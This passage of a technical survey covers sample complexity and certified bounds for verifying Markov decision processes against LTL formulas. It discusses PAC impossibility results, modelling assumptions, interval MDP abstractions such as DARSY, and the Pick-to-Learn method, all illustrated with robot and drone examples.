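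The new method had clearly lower errors overall. On the agreement protocol, it used only ten runs of ten steps each, while Polgreen and colleagues' method ran out of memory. Errors were largest for systems close to the boundary between meeting the requirement and failing it, where a slight shift in the posterior moves much of its probability across that boundary. The two unknown parameters had the same true value in all these tests, so the results give little evidence about systems in which they differ.

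A planner with this objective can act differently from one trying to satisfy the formula. A robot that only has to deliver one parcel gains nothing from testing a corridor it will not use, but the test may help show whether the whole system meets a requirement.

### How much the prior matters

More data usually reduces the influence of the prior, but for some formulas it may not. Suppose the robot shuttles between s4 and s5 and might slip into the dead end s3 with an unknown probability on each round trip. It has completed 50 trial round trips without a slip. Three priors give these expected probabilities:

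| Prior for the slip probability | Next 50 round trips without a slip | Shuttling forever |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.505 | 0 |
| Half the weight on exactly 0, the rest uniform | 0.990 | 0.981 |
| Exactly 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the uniform prior, the chance of another n round trips without a slip is 51/(51 + n), which is 51/101 for n = 50 and tends to 0 as n grows. Under the mixed prior, 50 trips without a slip have probability 1 if slips are impossible and 1/51 on average otherwise. The weight on "impossible" therefore rises from 1/2 to 51/52, or about 0.981. (Averaging the models would be disastrous here. The mean slip probability under the mixed posterior is only 1/2,704, but any positive number makes the probability of shuttling forever 0.)

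After 5,000 trips without a slip, the uniform prior also gives 0.990 for the next 50, so the choice of prior now matters little for a formula with a deadline. For the formula without a deadline, the uniform prior still gives 0, and no number of successful trips will change that, because this prior puts no weight on the slip probability being exactly 0. A Dirichlet prior that includes s3 among the possible next states gives 0 for the same reason, while one that omits s3 rules out the slip from the start.

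## How much data does a guarantee on an LTL formula require?

With 50 clean round trips, the probability of shuttling forever came out as 0, 0.981 or 1, depending on the prior. A planner who does not want a guarantee to rest on a prior can ask how many samples are enough whatever the true transition probabilities are. The usual form of the question is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The planner chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. A learning algorithm samples N transitions of the unknown MDP and returns a policy $\hat\pi$. If p(π) is the satisfaction probability of policy π in the true model and p* is the best achievable one, the algorithm must ensure that

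$$\Pr\big(p(\hat\pi)\ge p^*-\varepsilon\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, also require N to be polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. N must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the planner does not know them. Algorithms that meet this standard exist for discounted reward, but Yang and colleagues prove that none exist for most LTL formulas.

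### Which formulas can be learned from finite data?

The exceptions are the *finitary* formulas, whose truth depends only on the first H steps of a run, where H is fixed. For example, the two-try formula X a ∧ X X X b is finitary with H = 4. Yang and colleagues give a reward of 1 for satisfying such a formula within H steps, then apply an existing PAC algorithm for rewards over a limited time. The number of samples is polynomial in H, though the automaton can multiply the number of states by a factor doubly exponential in the formula's length.

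Every other LTL formula is unlearnable in this sense, including those for safety (G ¬hazard), reaching a goal while avoiding hazards (¬hazard U goal) and repeated service (G F goal).

The proof uses two models with three states. The robot starts in g and can never leave h or q, and the formula is F h.

| Action in g | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | h with probability p, otherwise g | q with probability p, otherwise g |
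| a2 | q with probability p, otherwise g | h with probability p, otherwise g |

Always choosing a1 succeeds with probability 1 in model 1 and 0 in model 2. Under any plan, the robot eventually leaves g, and the action that takes it out leads to h in exactly one of the models, so the plan's two satisfaction probabilities add up to 1. Therefore, if ε is below 0.5, no plan can be within ε of the optimum in both models.

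Until some sample leaves g, the data are equally likely under both models. An algorithm that has seen no exit therefore returns a good plan with probability at most 0.5 in at least one of them. N samples contain no exit with probability at least $(1-p)^N$, so keeping the failure probability below δ in both models requires

$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N\;\ge\;\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

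For δ = 0.05, this is 22 samples at p = 0.1, 2,302 at p = 0.001 and 2.3 million at p = 10⁻⁶. The models have three states and two actions whatever the value of p, so no bound that depends only on the permitted quantities can hold for all p.

Yang and colleagues extend the result to other formulas by relabelling the states. For every formula that is not finitary, some pattern of labels gives the formula one truth value if it repeats forever, but the run can leave the pattern at any time for a continuation that gives the other value. For G F goal, labelling g and h "goal" and leaving q unlabelled is enough. A run then satisfies the formula exactly when it ends in h, and the same lower bound applies. Longer patterns need chains and loops of states in place of g, h and q.

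Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas as a class. In their example, a robot must stay where it is, but the planner does not know which of two actions always keeps it there and which lets it escape with a tiny probability. Yang and colleagues point out that their own theorem is stronger because it rules out a PAC algorithm for each non-finitary formula individually, not just for the class as a whole.

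Alur and colleagues trace the difficulty to a lack of *robustness*. A specification is robust if the best plan for a sufficiently accurate estimate of the model is also nearly optimal in the true model. Discounted rewards are robust, but safety formulas are not. Suppose the estimate mixes up the two actions and gives the one-in-a-billion escape probability to the wrong one. Every transition probability is still accurate to about nine decimal places, but the best plan for the estimate fails with probability 1 in the true model.

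### Experiments with existing learning algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested whether more samples are needed in practice. They built 15 algorithms by combining five ways of turning an LTL formula into rewards with three standard learning methods. On the two-model example, they varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they repeated the training to estimate how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the optimum.

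For each p, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller p required more samples. The paper describes the number of samples needed for a success rate of 0.9 as growing exponentially. Since p fell by a constant factor from one setting to the next, growth in proportion to 1/p, as in the lower bound, would also fit that description. A second test, on a grid with cells where the robot often gets stuck for a step, led to the same conclusion.

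The proof already rules out a general PAC algorithm, so the experiments add little on that point. They show that the difficulty also arises when probabilities are not extremely small. A planner who does not know p cannot tell from the training itself whether it has run long enough.

### Transitions that nobody has seen

Observing a transition once proves that it exists, but no amount of data can rule out a transition that has never been observed. If a transition has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or about 3/n, which is 0.003 for 1,000 trials.

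How much this matters depends on the formula. Suppose the robot has shuttled n times between s4 and s5 without slipping into the dead end s3, and the planner assumes the highest slip probability that the data allow:

| Clean round trips so far | Highest slip probability | Next 50 trips all clean | Next 1,000 trips all clean | Shuttling forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.861 | 0.05 | 0 |
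| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 0.9985 | 0.970 | 0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0000003 | 0.99999 | 0.9997 | 0 |

More data improve the results in every column except the last. The true probability in that column is 1 if slips are impossible and 0 if they are possible, so it depends on a transition that the planner has never observed. An unseen transition can also help, for example if a door occasionally opens but has stayed shut all 1,000 times so far.

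Guarantees for formulas over infinite runs therefore need some knowledge that does not come from the samples. Any of several kinds is enough, but each has a drawback.

### A known transition graph

If an engineer can list the possible next states for every state and action, the planner can compute the accepting end components before collecting any data. It then only has to estimate the probability of reaching them.

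Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, define a good approximation as a model with the same transition graph as the true one and nearly the same probabilities. They also use a time T within which the best plan has almost its full chance of reaching an accepting end component. If T is large enough that this chance is within ε of the full chance, their algorithm returns a policy within 3ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. It does not grow with the size of the automaton, because the unknown probabilities belong to the MDP, but a longer formula may need a larger T.

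Neither the graph nor T is enough by itself. Suppose both actions at g can lead to h and q, one with probabilities 0.9p and 0.1p and the other with 0.1p and 0.9p. The two models then have the same graph, so the planner again needs to see an exit, which takes about 1/p samples. T reflects this because it grows as p shrinks. But in Alur and colleagues' example, the best plan is in an accepting end component from the start, so T is zero however rare the escape is. The planner can then tell which action is safe only from the graph.

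Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, classify Fu and Topcu's method as one that needs the transition graph. Fu and Topcu, however, write that their algorithm has identified the graph once it has sampled every state often enough. The classification seems right, because Fu and Topcu's test for "often enough" uses the estimated variance of each transition probability, and this estimate is zero for a transition that has never occurred.

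In an example with eight states, Fu and Topcu set T = 15 and δ = 0.05. The algorithm took 55,321 steps for an error of at most 0.05 and 274,968 steps for an error of at most 0.01. In the first case the actual error was 0.0045, so the bound requires far more data than this example needs.

### A known minimum probability

An engineer who cannot list the possible transitions may still be able to give a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on their probabilities. The planner can then rule out a transition that it has not seen after enough trials. If $p_{\min}=0.01$, a transition that exists goes unseen in 299 trials with probability below 0.05. If $p_{\min}=0.001$, the same confidence takes 2,995 trials. To rule out many transitions, the planner must divide the allowed error probability δ among them, but the number of trials needed for each grows only logarithmically with the number of transitions.

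*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) uses this assumption to bound the highest probability of reaching a target, working from samples alone, and shows how to extend the method to LTL. For every state and action, the algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on that probability. It simulates runs and updates each bound to the average of the bounds at many sampled next states. In an end component the upper bound can get stuck at 1, as it did for the robot at the door. The algorithm therefore looks for regions that the runs have not left for a long time, and treats each as an end component once the chance of a mistake is small enough. It stops when the two bounds at the start state are close.

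*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), a much longer version, rewrites the proofs and corrects several errors. It presents the sampling algorithm mainly as a proof that such guarantees are possible. The upper bound is unusual because most simulation methods for MDPs show only that some plan achieves a certain probability, not that no plan does better.

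Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) also assume a minimum probability, but let the planner stop at any time. Their method returns a policy and the error bound it can guarantee so far. As Yang and colleagues note, this bound can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

The result depends heavily on $p_{\min}$ being correct. If the planner assumes 0.01 and the true slip probability is 0.0001, 299 trials will miss the slip with probability 0.97. When that happens, the planner certifies a satisfaction probability of 1 for repeated service from s4, although the true value is 0.

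### A simulator that can start anywhere

A *generative model* is a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state and action the planner chooses. If a robot passes through a certain corridor in one run out of 100, it needs about 29,900 runs to collect 299 samples there. With a generative model, the planner can collect them in 299 queries. Perez and colleagues list a PAC algorithm for LTL by Voloshin and colleagues (2022) that assumes access to a generative model.

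Such a simulator cannot restore the guarantee by itself. Yang and colleagues' proof explicitly covers algorithms that can sample any state, because starting in g does not make the exit from g more likely. A PAC guarantee in this setting requires some further knowledge of the transition probabilities.

### A bound on the recurrence time

Perez and colleagues need neither the graph nor a minimum probability. They instead assume a bound on how long runs take to settle into their permanent behavior. A run settles when it enters a bottom component, which it can never leave. The *ε-recurrence time* of a Markov chain is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps from the start visits every state of some bottom component twice. For an MDP, it is the largest such time over all deterministic policies without memory. (The MDP here is the product, so these policies are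 enough for LTL.)

In the two-model example with ε = 0.05, T is about 300 at p = 0.01 and about 3,000 at p = 0.001. If shuttling on the grid led to a slip once in a billion round trips, T would be in the hundreds of millions or more. An engineer who says T is at most 50 is therefore also ruling out such slips.

With a bound on T, the algorithm, called ω-PAC, works as follows:

1. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and treats a state-action pair as known after k tries. In its learned model, known pairs have the observed frequencies, and all other pairs lead to an extra state that satisfies the formula.
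2. It computes the best policy for this learned model. Since an unknown pair looks like certain success, the policy tends to explore.
3. It runs the policy on the real system for T steps from the start and updates the counts.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the policy can reach only known pairs within T steps, then returns the policy.

With S the set of states and A the set of actions, the required number of tries is

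$$k=\left\lceil\frac{1}{2}\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}\Big)\left(\frac{|S|\,T}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\right\rceil$$

With this k, all estimated probabilities are within ε/(|S|T) of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. Each step adds at most |S| times this amount, or ε/T, to the error in the probability of reaching any given state, so the error after T steps is at most ε. The learned model may still lack a transition too rare to appear in k tries, but such a transition hardly affects runs of T steps, and by the definition of T, nearly all runs have settled by then. Perez and colleagues show that any memoryless policy's satisfaction probability differs by at most 3ε between the learned and true models. The returned policy is therefore within 6ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

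They also bound the number of steps during learning at which the current policy is more than 9ε below the optimum. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, it is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{|S|^3\,|A|\,T^3}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

where the tilde means that the expression leaves out logarithmic factors.

The first experiment uses a small grid with a trap, where the robot has to visit two cells again and again. The product has 12 states and four actions, T is 19, and Perez and colleagues set ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. With these values, k is about 71 million tries for each state-action pair, and the guarantee is only that the policy is within 0.3 of the optimum with probability 0.9. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy it returned was optimal. In the second experiment, on a chain of eight states, they ran the algorithm 20 times for each of several values of k, and a k much smaller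 than the theorem requires was usually enough. Perez and colleagues conclude that it should be possible to tighten the bounds.

A planner who knows only $p_{\min}$ can compute a bound on T from it, but the bound is very loose. Perez and colleagues prove that

$$T\;\le\;2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\!\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}$$

In the grid experiment, the smallest transition probability is 0.2, which gives the bound T ≤ 22 billion, while the true value of T is 19. Since the number of steps grows with T³, a planner given only a minimum transition probability should use a method designed for that case.

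Checking one fixed plan takes far less data than finding the best one. Perez and colleagues sketch a method that runs many simulations of the plan, each T steps long. For each run, the method finds the group of states in which the run appears to have settled and checks whether visiting them forever satisfies the formula. With 738 runs, the fraction that pass this check is within 0.1 of the true satisfaction probability with 95% confidence, however many states there are.

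Quantities of this kind also appear in recent work on related problems. *Concurrent stochastic games* are models in which several players move at the same time. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) gives an algorithm for learning them over a horizon of H steps from

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R_{\max}^2\,H^4\,|S|^2\,|A|}{\varepsilon^2\,p_{\text{reach}}}\right)$$

sampled runs, where $R_{\max}$ limits the rewards and $p_{\text{reach}}$ reflects how hard it is to reach the states that need sampling. The dependence on ε is milder than in Perez and colleagues' bound, but the objective is reward and not an LTL formula. For infinite runs, an effective horizon takes the place of H, so the planner still needs to know how soon the future stops mattering.

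### A different formula

The planner can also keep the weak assumptions and add a deadline to the requirement, which makes any of the usual formulas finitary. "Avoid the hazard for 1,000 steps" is learnable without further knowledge, although the amount of data needed grows with the deadline. The planner needs about 58H observed round trips, all without slips, to guarantee with 95% confidence that H round trips will all be clean with probability 0.95.

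Discounting replaces the fixed deadline with a random one. In Littman and colleagues' geometric version of LTL, each temporal operator expires after a random time. If "always" expires with probability 0.001 per step, a slip probability of 10⁻⁶ per step lowers the satisfaction probability from 1 to about 0.999, whereas under ordinary LTL it falls to 0. Yang and colleagues conjecture that a related family of relaxed LTL objectives is PAC-learnable for any fixed parameters.

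However, discounting can change which plan is best. Suppose a safe route always reaches the goal but takes 5,000 steps, and a shortcut reaches it in one step with probability 0.05 and otherwise destroys the robot. Under ordinary LTL, the safe route is better for F goal. With an expiry probability of 0.001 per step, the safe route succeeds with probability only 0.007, so the shortcut becomes the better plan. A low enough expiry rate would correct this, but the rate required depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues note the same problem in several published translations of LTL into rewards. For safety formulas, they prove that no step-by-step translation into discounted rewards can ensure that a nearly optimal plan for the rewards is nearly optimal for the formula.

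### Which assumptions can a practitioner defend?

The answer depends mostly on where the randomness comes from. In a communication protocol, the program code determines which transitions are possible when a device makes a random choice. If the device draws eight random bits per choice, each possible outcome has a probability of at least 1/256. It is therefore easy to defend the assumptions that the possible transitions and a minimum probability are known for the device's choices, but not for the network, which may lose messages.

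An engineer can usually rule out some transitions for a physical robot, such as jumping three cells in one move, but can hardly claim that a wheel never comes off. There is also no good reason to assume that the probability of a wheel coming off is either zero or at least 0.001. Choosing a minimum probability to keep the sample size manageable provides no evidence that the robot's transitions satisfy it.

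The recurrence time is even harder to defend, because it depends on the slowest of all memoryless policies in an unknown model. Observing that runs seem to settle quickly does not establish it, since a robot that will slip once in a million trips also seems to settle. A generative model is a realistic assumption for a planner who works with a simulator, but the guarantee then covers the simulator, which may not match the robot.

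The remaining option is the deadline, which an engineer can often justify from the robot's service life, but the guarantee can still require an impractical amount of data. A robot that makes 20 round trips a day for five years makes 36,500 trips, and guaranteeing that all of them are clean with probability 0.95 takes about 2.1 million clean test trips. It may be easier to change the system so that the slip matters less. If someone returns the robot from s3 to s4 whenever it slips, s3 is no longer a dead end, and the robot can keep visiting the goal whether or not slips are possible.

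## How are certified bounds computed from a data set?

When the data set is fixed, a planner cannot choose the sample size. It can only compute a plan and use the data to bound the probability that the plan satisfies the specification, usually with a lower bound λ that holds with confidence 1 − δ. A valid bound always exists, because λ = 0 is trivially correct. This does not contradict the impossibility results for LTL, which concern finding a near-optimal plan. Methods differ in how far λ lies below the true probability.

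### From counts to a lower bound

In the standard calculation, the planner first counts how often each action led from each state to each next state. It turns the counts into a confidence interval for each transition probability, dividing the total error probability δ among the intervals so that all are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. It then solves the interval MDP for the plan with the highest worst-case probability of satisfying the specification, and λ is that probability.

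Suppose the model has 100 uncertain transitions, every state and action has 1,000 samples, and δ = 0.01. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities (the union bound), so each interval may be wrong with probability 0.0001. Hoeffding's inequality then gives every interval the half-width

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.0001)}{2\cdot 1000}}\approx 0.070$$

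With 10,000 transitions the half-width would rise only to 0.085, because it depends on the number of transitions through a logarithm. Halving the half-width takes four times as many samples.

For the same number of samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives rare and common transitions intervals of the same width, although counts of rare events vary less. The Clopper-Pearson interval instead uses the binomial distribution of the count. Its upper end is the transition probability at which the chance of a count no higher than the observed one is half the allowed error probability, and its lower end is the transition probability at which the chance of a count no lower than the observed one is also half.

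| Occurrences in 1,000 trials | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.070 | 0 to 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.030 to 0.170 | 0.067 to 0.142 |
| 500 | 0.430 to 0.570 | 0.438 to 0.562 |

On the robot grid, the guarantee λ for repeated service equals the lowest allowed probability that "south" leads to s4, provided the engineer knows that shuttling between s4 and s5 cannot fail. If 100 of 1,000 trials of "south" end in s4, Hoeffding's inequality gives a λ of 0.030 and Clopper-Pearson gives 0.067.

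Knowing the model's structure can narrow the intervals further. An action with two possible next states needs only one interval, because the two probabilities add to 1. Cells that share one slip probability can also pool their samples. With 25,000 samples from 25 such cells, and the whole error allowance assigned to that one probability, even Hoeffding's half-width falls to 0.010.

If all the intervals are correct, the worst-case bound is valid for every plan. The planner can therefore choose its plan after examining the data, and later switch to another formula without collecting more. Because the bound covers every plan, it is loose on longer tasks. Suppose a plan has 20 different moves in a row, a failed move leads to a dead end, and each move succeeded in 990 of 1,000 trials. The estimated satisfaction probability is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. With the error allowance above, the worst-case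 bound λ is 0.19 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.56 with Clopper-Pearson.

Dividing the allowed error δ among 100 transitions explains little of the remaining gap. A planner that fixed the plan in advance and divided δ among one-sided bounds for only its 20 moves would still get a certified bound of at most 0.60. Most of the gap arises because the interval MDP sets all 20 success probabilities to their lower limits at once, although 20 independent sets of trials would almost never all overestimate success by that much.

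### Credible bounds

A Bayesian planner fixes a plan, draws many models from the posterior, computes the plan's satisfaction probability in each, and reports the value that 99% of these probabilities exceed. This *credible bound* does not require assuming that all the success probabilities take their worst plausible values at once. For the 20 moves, with an independent uniform prior on each success probability, the bound is about 0.77.

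The credible bound is higher, but its 99% has a different meaning. Given this prior and this data set, the true satisfaction probability is at least 0.77 with probability 0.99. A 99% confidence bound is correct for at least 99% of the data sets that the true model could produce, whatever that model is, but this does not give the probability that the bound is correct for the data set at hand.

Suppose "south" from the start of the grid never reaches s4 in 50 trials. The 95% confidence lower bound for that transition is 0. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible lower bound is 0.001, so the planner would report a small but positive chance of repeated service. If s4 is unreachable, that result is wrong for every data set, not just for one in twenty. The error comes from the uniform prior, which rules out a probability of exactly zero, as it did with the slips into s3.

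Planners that keep learning while they operate can also update intervals directly. They start from a prior interval $[\underline p,\overline p]$ and a strength n, which is the number of trials the prior is worth. After k occurrences in N trials, the new interval is

$$\left[\frac{n\,\underline p+k}{n+N},\;\; \frac{n\,\overline p+k}{n+N}\right]$$

This is the range of posterior means for a set of Beta priors, so the interval MDP now represents a credal set. With a prior interval of [0.05, 0.5] and n = 10, five occurrences in 50 trials give [0.092, 0.167], and 50 in 500 give [0.099, 0.108]. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 50 in 500 is much wider, about [0.075, 0.130].

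The narrow interval has no confidence level. A true probability of 0.12 could easily produce 50 occurrences in 500 trials, yet [0.099, 0.108] does not contain 0.12. A planner can use such intervals to choose a good plan early and revise it with little computation, but the worst case it computes from them is not a certified bound. A wrong prior can also slow learning. One remedy is to keep a second, smaller prior strength and use it whenever the observed frequency falls outside the prior interval.

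### When the planner samples whole models

Sometimes the model varies at random. For example, a delivery drone meets different wind each day, and a simulator or weather records may supply independent samples of a day's wind, each of which determines a complete MDP. The *scenario approach* derives guarantees from how a decision performs on random samples, even when their distribution is unknown.

Suppose the planner has a fixed plan and 300 sampled models, each describing one day, and the plan's lowest satisfaction probability is 0.82. If the plan did worse than that on a fraction ε of all days, the sample would include none of those days with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{300}$. Setting this to 0.01 gives ε = 0.015. With 99% confidence, the plan therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.82 on at least 98.5% of days.

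The planner can also decide in advance to disregard the five worst samples. If the sixth-lowest satisfaction probability is 0.90, then with 99% confidence at least 95.7% of days reach 0.90. For a single flight on a random day, the guaranteed satisfaction probability is 0.985 · 0.82 ≈ 0.81 using all samples and 0.957 · 0.90 ≈ 0.86 without the worst five, so disregarding them gives a higher bound here.

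These figures apply when the plan was fixed before the models were drawn. If the planner used the same 300 models to choose the plan, the plan may suit them better than it suits new ones. The bound can be corrected for this when only a few of the models determined the choice. For example, the risk bound is 5.5% if the planner could have obtained the same plan from five of the 300 models, using a selection rule that meets certain conditions, and the plan reaches the required level in the other 295.

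If the planner knows each day's model only through recorded transitions, it can compute a confidence bound for each day and then add the errors. With an error of 0.00001 per day, 300 days add 0.003 to the total.

A scenario bound applies to the next model drawn from the distribution, not to one fixed but unknown model. If the planner draws its samples from a posterior, however, the result is a credible bound on the satisfaction probability in the fixed model.

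### Turning a continuous system into an interval MDP

A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so no state recurs exactly and repeat visits can't be counted. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool that avoids this problem by dividing the state space into boxes. Each box becomes one state of an interval MDP, and all points in a box must carry the same labels. Everything outside the chosen region becomes a single sink state that counts as failure.

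Each sample records the successor of one point in a box, but the interval has to be right for every point in the box. The tool therefore needs a *Lipschitz bound* L on the dynamics, which means that two starting points at distance r have successors at most L·r apart under the same input and random disturbance. The tool surrounds each observed successor with a ball large enough to contain the successor from any other point in the starting box under that input and disturbance. A sample counts towards the lower bound for a target box only if its ball lies entirely inside that box, and towards the upper bound if the ball touches it. The Clopper-Pearson formula turns the two counts into an interval.

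A one-dimensional example shows how much precision this loses. Let the boxes be 0.05 wide and L = 0.8, with all samples taken at the center of the starting box, so each ball has radius 0.02. Suppose the successors spread evenly over a stretch 0.4 long, which covers eight boxes. A box in the middle of the stretch receives a fraction 0.125 of them. Only those in its central 0.01 count towards the lower bound, which is therefore 0.025, while the upper bound is 0.225. More samples do not narrow this interval. Halving the width of every box does not narrow it relative to the box's share of the successors either, because the balls shrink in proportion to the boxes.

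*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by dividing each starting box into smaller cells called voxels. This shrinks the balls without shrinking the targets, and the plan can use a different input in each voxel. In the test problem, a car must reach a parking area through a maze, with no time limit and with noise in its speed, steering and position. The experiment used 200 million samples, 144 boxes, nine voxels per box and 121 possible inputs, which leaves about 1,275 samples for each combination of voxel and input. Building the interval MDP took 72 minutes, and solving it took less than a second. Without voxels, the certified probabilities were vacuous.

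Nazeri and colleagues allow each interval an error probability of 0.05/10,000 and claim 95% confidence overall because the final model has 8,199 transitions. That count seems too low, because each transition combines intervals from nine voxels, and the method selects the input for each voxel by comparing intervals computed from the same data. A union bound over every combination of voxel, input and target box would cover about 23 million intervals. By Hoeffding's formula, this correction would widen the intervals by only about a quarter.

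DARSY divides the error by the total number of intervals. It also reduces the imprecision in a different way, by bounding the probability of landing in a *block* of neighboring boxes. In the one-dimensional example, the separate intervals for four boxes in the middle of the stretch allow their total probability to be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90. A ball that straddles two boxes of the same block still lies inside the block, so the block's own interval runs only from 0.40 to 0.60. Badings and colleagues call the result a two-layer interval MDP. Solving it needs only a small extension of the sorting procedure.

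Boxes that no sample reached cause a separate problem because their upper probability bounds are still above zero. One benchmark controls four temperatures and has about 430 million transitions. With a total error of 0.001 and 1,000 samples per state and action, the upper bound for an unreached box is 0.027, so in the worst case almost all the probability could go to 37 boxes where no sample landed. DARSY therefore uses a small first batch of samples to select the boxes that the system is likely to reach. It then computes the intervals from a second, independent batch and assigns any probability of landing elsewhere to the sink. This can only lower the computed satisfaction probability, so the bound stays valid.

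### Certified and simulated probabilities

Badings and colleagues ran the tool on 13 benchmarks at 99.9% confidence and then simulated each resulting plan 1,000 times. These are five of the results:

| Benchmark | Abstraction | λ, 1,000 samples | λ, 10,000 samples | λ, 100,000 samples | Simulated, 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, reach and avoid | one layer | 0.917 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
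| Vehicle in the plane, longer formula | one layer | 0.474 | 0.937 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Mountain car, reach and avoid | one layer | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Pendulum with Gaussian noise | one layer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| | two layers | 0.000 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 1.000 |
| One temperature, safety | one layer | 0.021 | 0.302 | 0.548 | 0.993 |
| | two layers | 0.246 | 0.696 | 0.800 | 0.993 |

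The sample sizes are for each state-action pair. The vehicle has about 36,000 pairs, so its bound of 0.937 took about 360 million simulated steps, and the mountain car's bound of 0.974 took about 75 billion. Collecting this many steps is feasible in a simulator but not on a physical robot. The mountain car needs so many because it takes many steps to reach the top of the hill, and the imprecision of each step accumulates, as it did over the 20 moves.

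In the first three rows, more data close most of the gap. In the last two benchmarks, a large gap remains at 100,000 samples, and the second layer removes part of it, which suggests that the boxes cause much of the looseness. On most of the other benchmarks, the second layer changed λ by a few percentage points at most. It occasionally lowered λ slightly because more intervals share the same error allowance.

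A poor bound can also lead to a poor plan. With 1,000 samples, the certified bound is 0.000 for both abstractions of the pendulum, but in simulation the plan from the one-layer model succeeded in 10.8% of runs and the plan from the two-layer model in 99.7%.

DARSY handles *co-safe* formulas, for which a finite part of the run is enough to prove success, and safety up to a deadline, but not repeated service. The certificate also depends on the Lipschitz bound, which engineers can sometimes derive from physical knowledge or estimate from data under further smoothness assumptions. The experiments used a precomputed bound for each simulated system, so they do not show how the tool performs with a guessed bound. If the guess is too low, the balls are too small and λ can exceed the true probability.

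In *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, Zhang and Soudjani (2025) also estimate a Lipschitz constant from the data. Their constant describes how fast the probability density of the next state changes with the current state. They estimate this density by placing a smooth bump at each observed transition and adding the bumps up. The noise may have any distribution, even a very heavy-tailed one, as long as the density's second derivatives and certain third derivatives are bounded.

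With n samples and d state dimensions, the errors in the transition probabilities and in the Lipschitz constant shrink in proportion to

$$n^{-1/(3+d)}$$

Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions and 512 times as much in six. The result is also *asymptotic*, meaning that it drops terms that vanish as n grows. It shows that the computed satisfaction probabilities approach the true ones, but it does not give a bound for a particular data set, whereas DARSY's bound holds at any sample size.

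### Certifying the plan instead of the model

The interval methods all certify a model first and then derive a guarantee for the plan. If only one plan needs a guarantee, running that plan repeatedly can provide one directly. In the 20-move example, 1,000 complete runs use at most 20,000 moves, no more than the interval methods needed for the same 20 moves. If 818 of the runs succeed, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the plan's success probability is 0.79 at 99% confidence.

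| Method for the 20-move plan | Lower bound (99%) | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding intervals | 0.19 | every plan |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals | 0.56 | every plan |
| Posterior with uniform priors | 0.77 | every plan taken singly, if the prior is accepted |
| 1,000 complete test runs | 0.79 | this plan and this formula |

The test runs must be fresh, however. A planner with only 50 recorded runs would have to hold some back for testing, which leaves fewer for finding a good plan. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, avoid this split by using all the data for both purposes. Their data points are whole disturbance records, such as the gusts during one flight. The method, called P2L, keeps a training set T that is empty at first:

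1. It computes an initial plan from a very small part of the data, which it then sets aside.
2. It replays the current plan against every record outside T. If the plan fails on any of them, it moves one of the failures into T.
3. It builds an interval MDP from the records in T, computes a new plan and returns to step 2.
4. It stops when the plan succeeds on every record outside T.

The interval MDP in step 3 need not contain the true model. It is only a heuristic for finding plans, and any other design method could take its place. The guarantee comes from the final size of T. If T contains k of the N records, then with confidence 1 − δ the plan's failure probability is at most the solution ε, between k/N and 1, of

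$$\sum_{j=1}^{N-k}\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^{j}}\binom{N-j}{k}\;=\;\frac{N}{\delta}\binom{N}{k}$$

The records outside T act as a test that the plan has passed. This test is weaker than one on fresh records, because the method determined which records stayed outside T. With N = 49, k = 7 and δ = 0.008, the failure probability is at most 0.36, whereas 42 successes in 42 fresh runs would bound it by 0.11. However, the fresh test would require 42 additional records.

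Paccagnan and colleagues compared P2L with a standard interval abstraction on a simulated drone that must reach a target within 64 steps while avoiding obstacles in gusty wind. They gave both methods the same data and δ of 0.008, and repeated each test 100 times. With 50 records, P2L certified a success probability above 64% on average, and the standard abstraction certified 38%. P2L also found better plans, especially when records were few. P2L could use much narrower intervals because it set their error to 0.5, which is too high for a useful certificate but acceptable in a heuristic.

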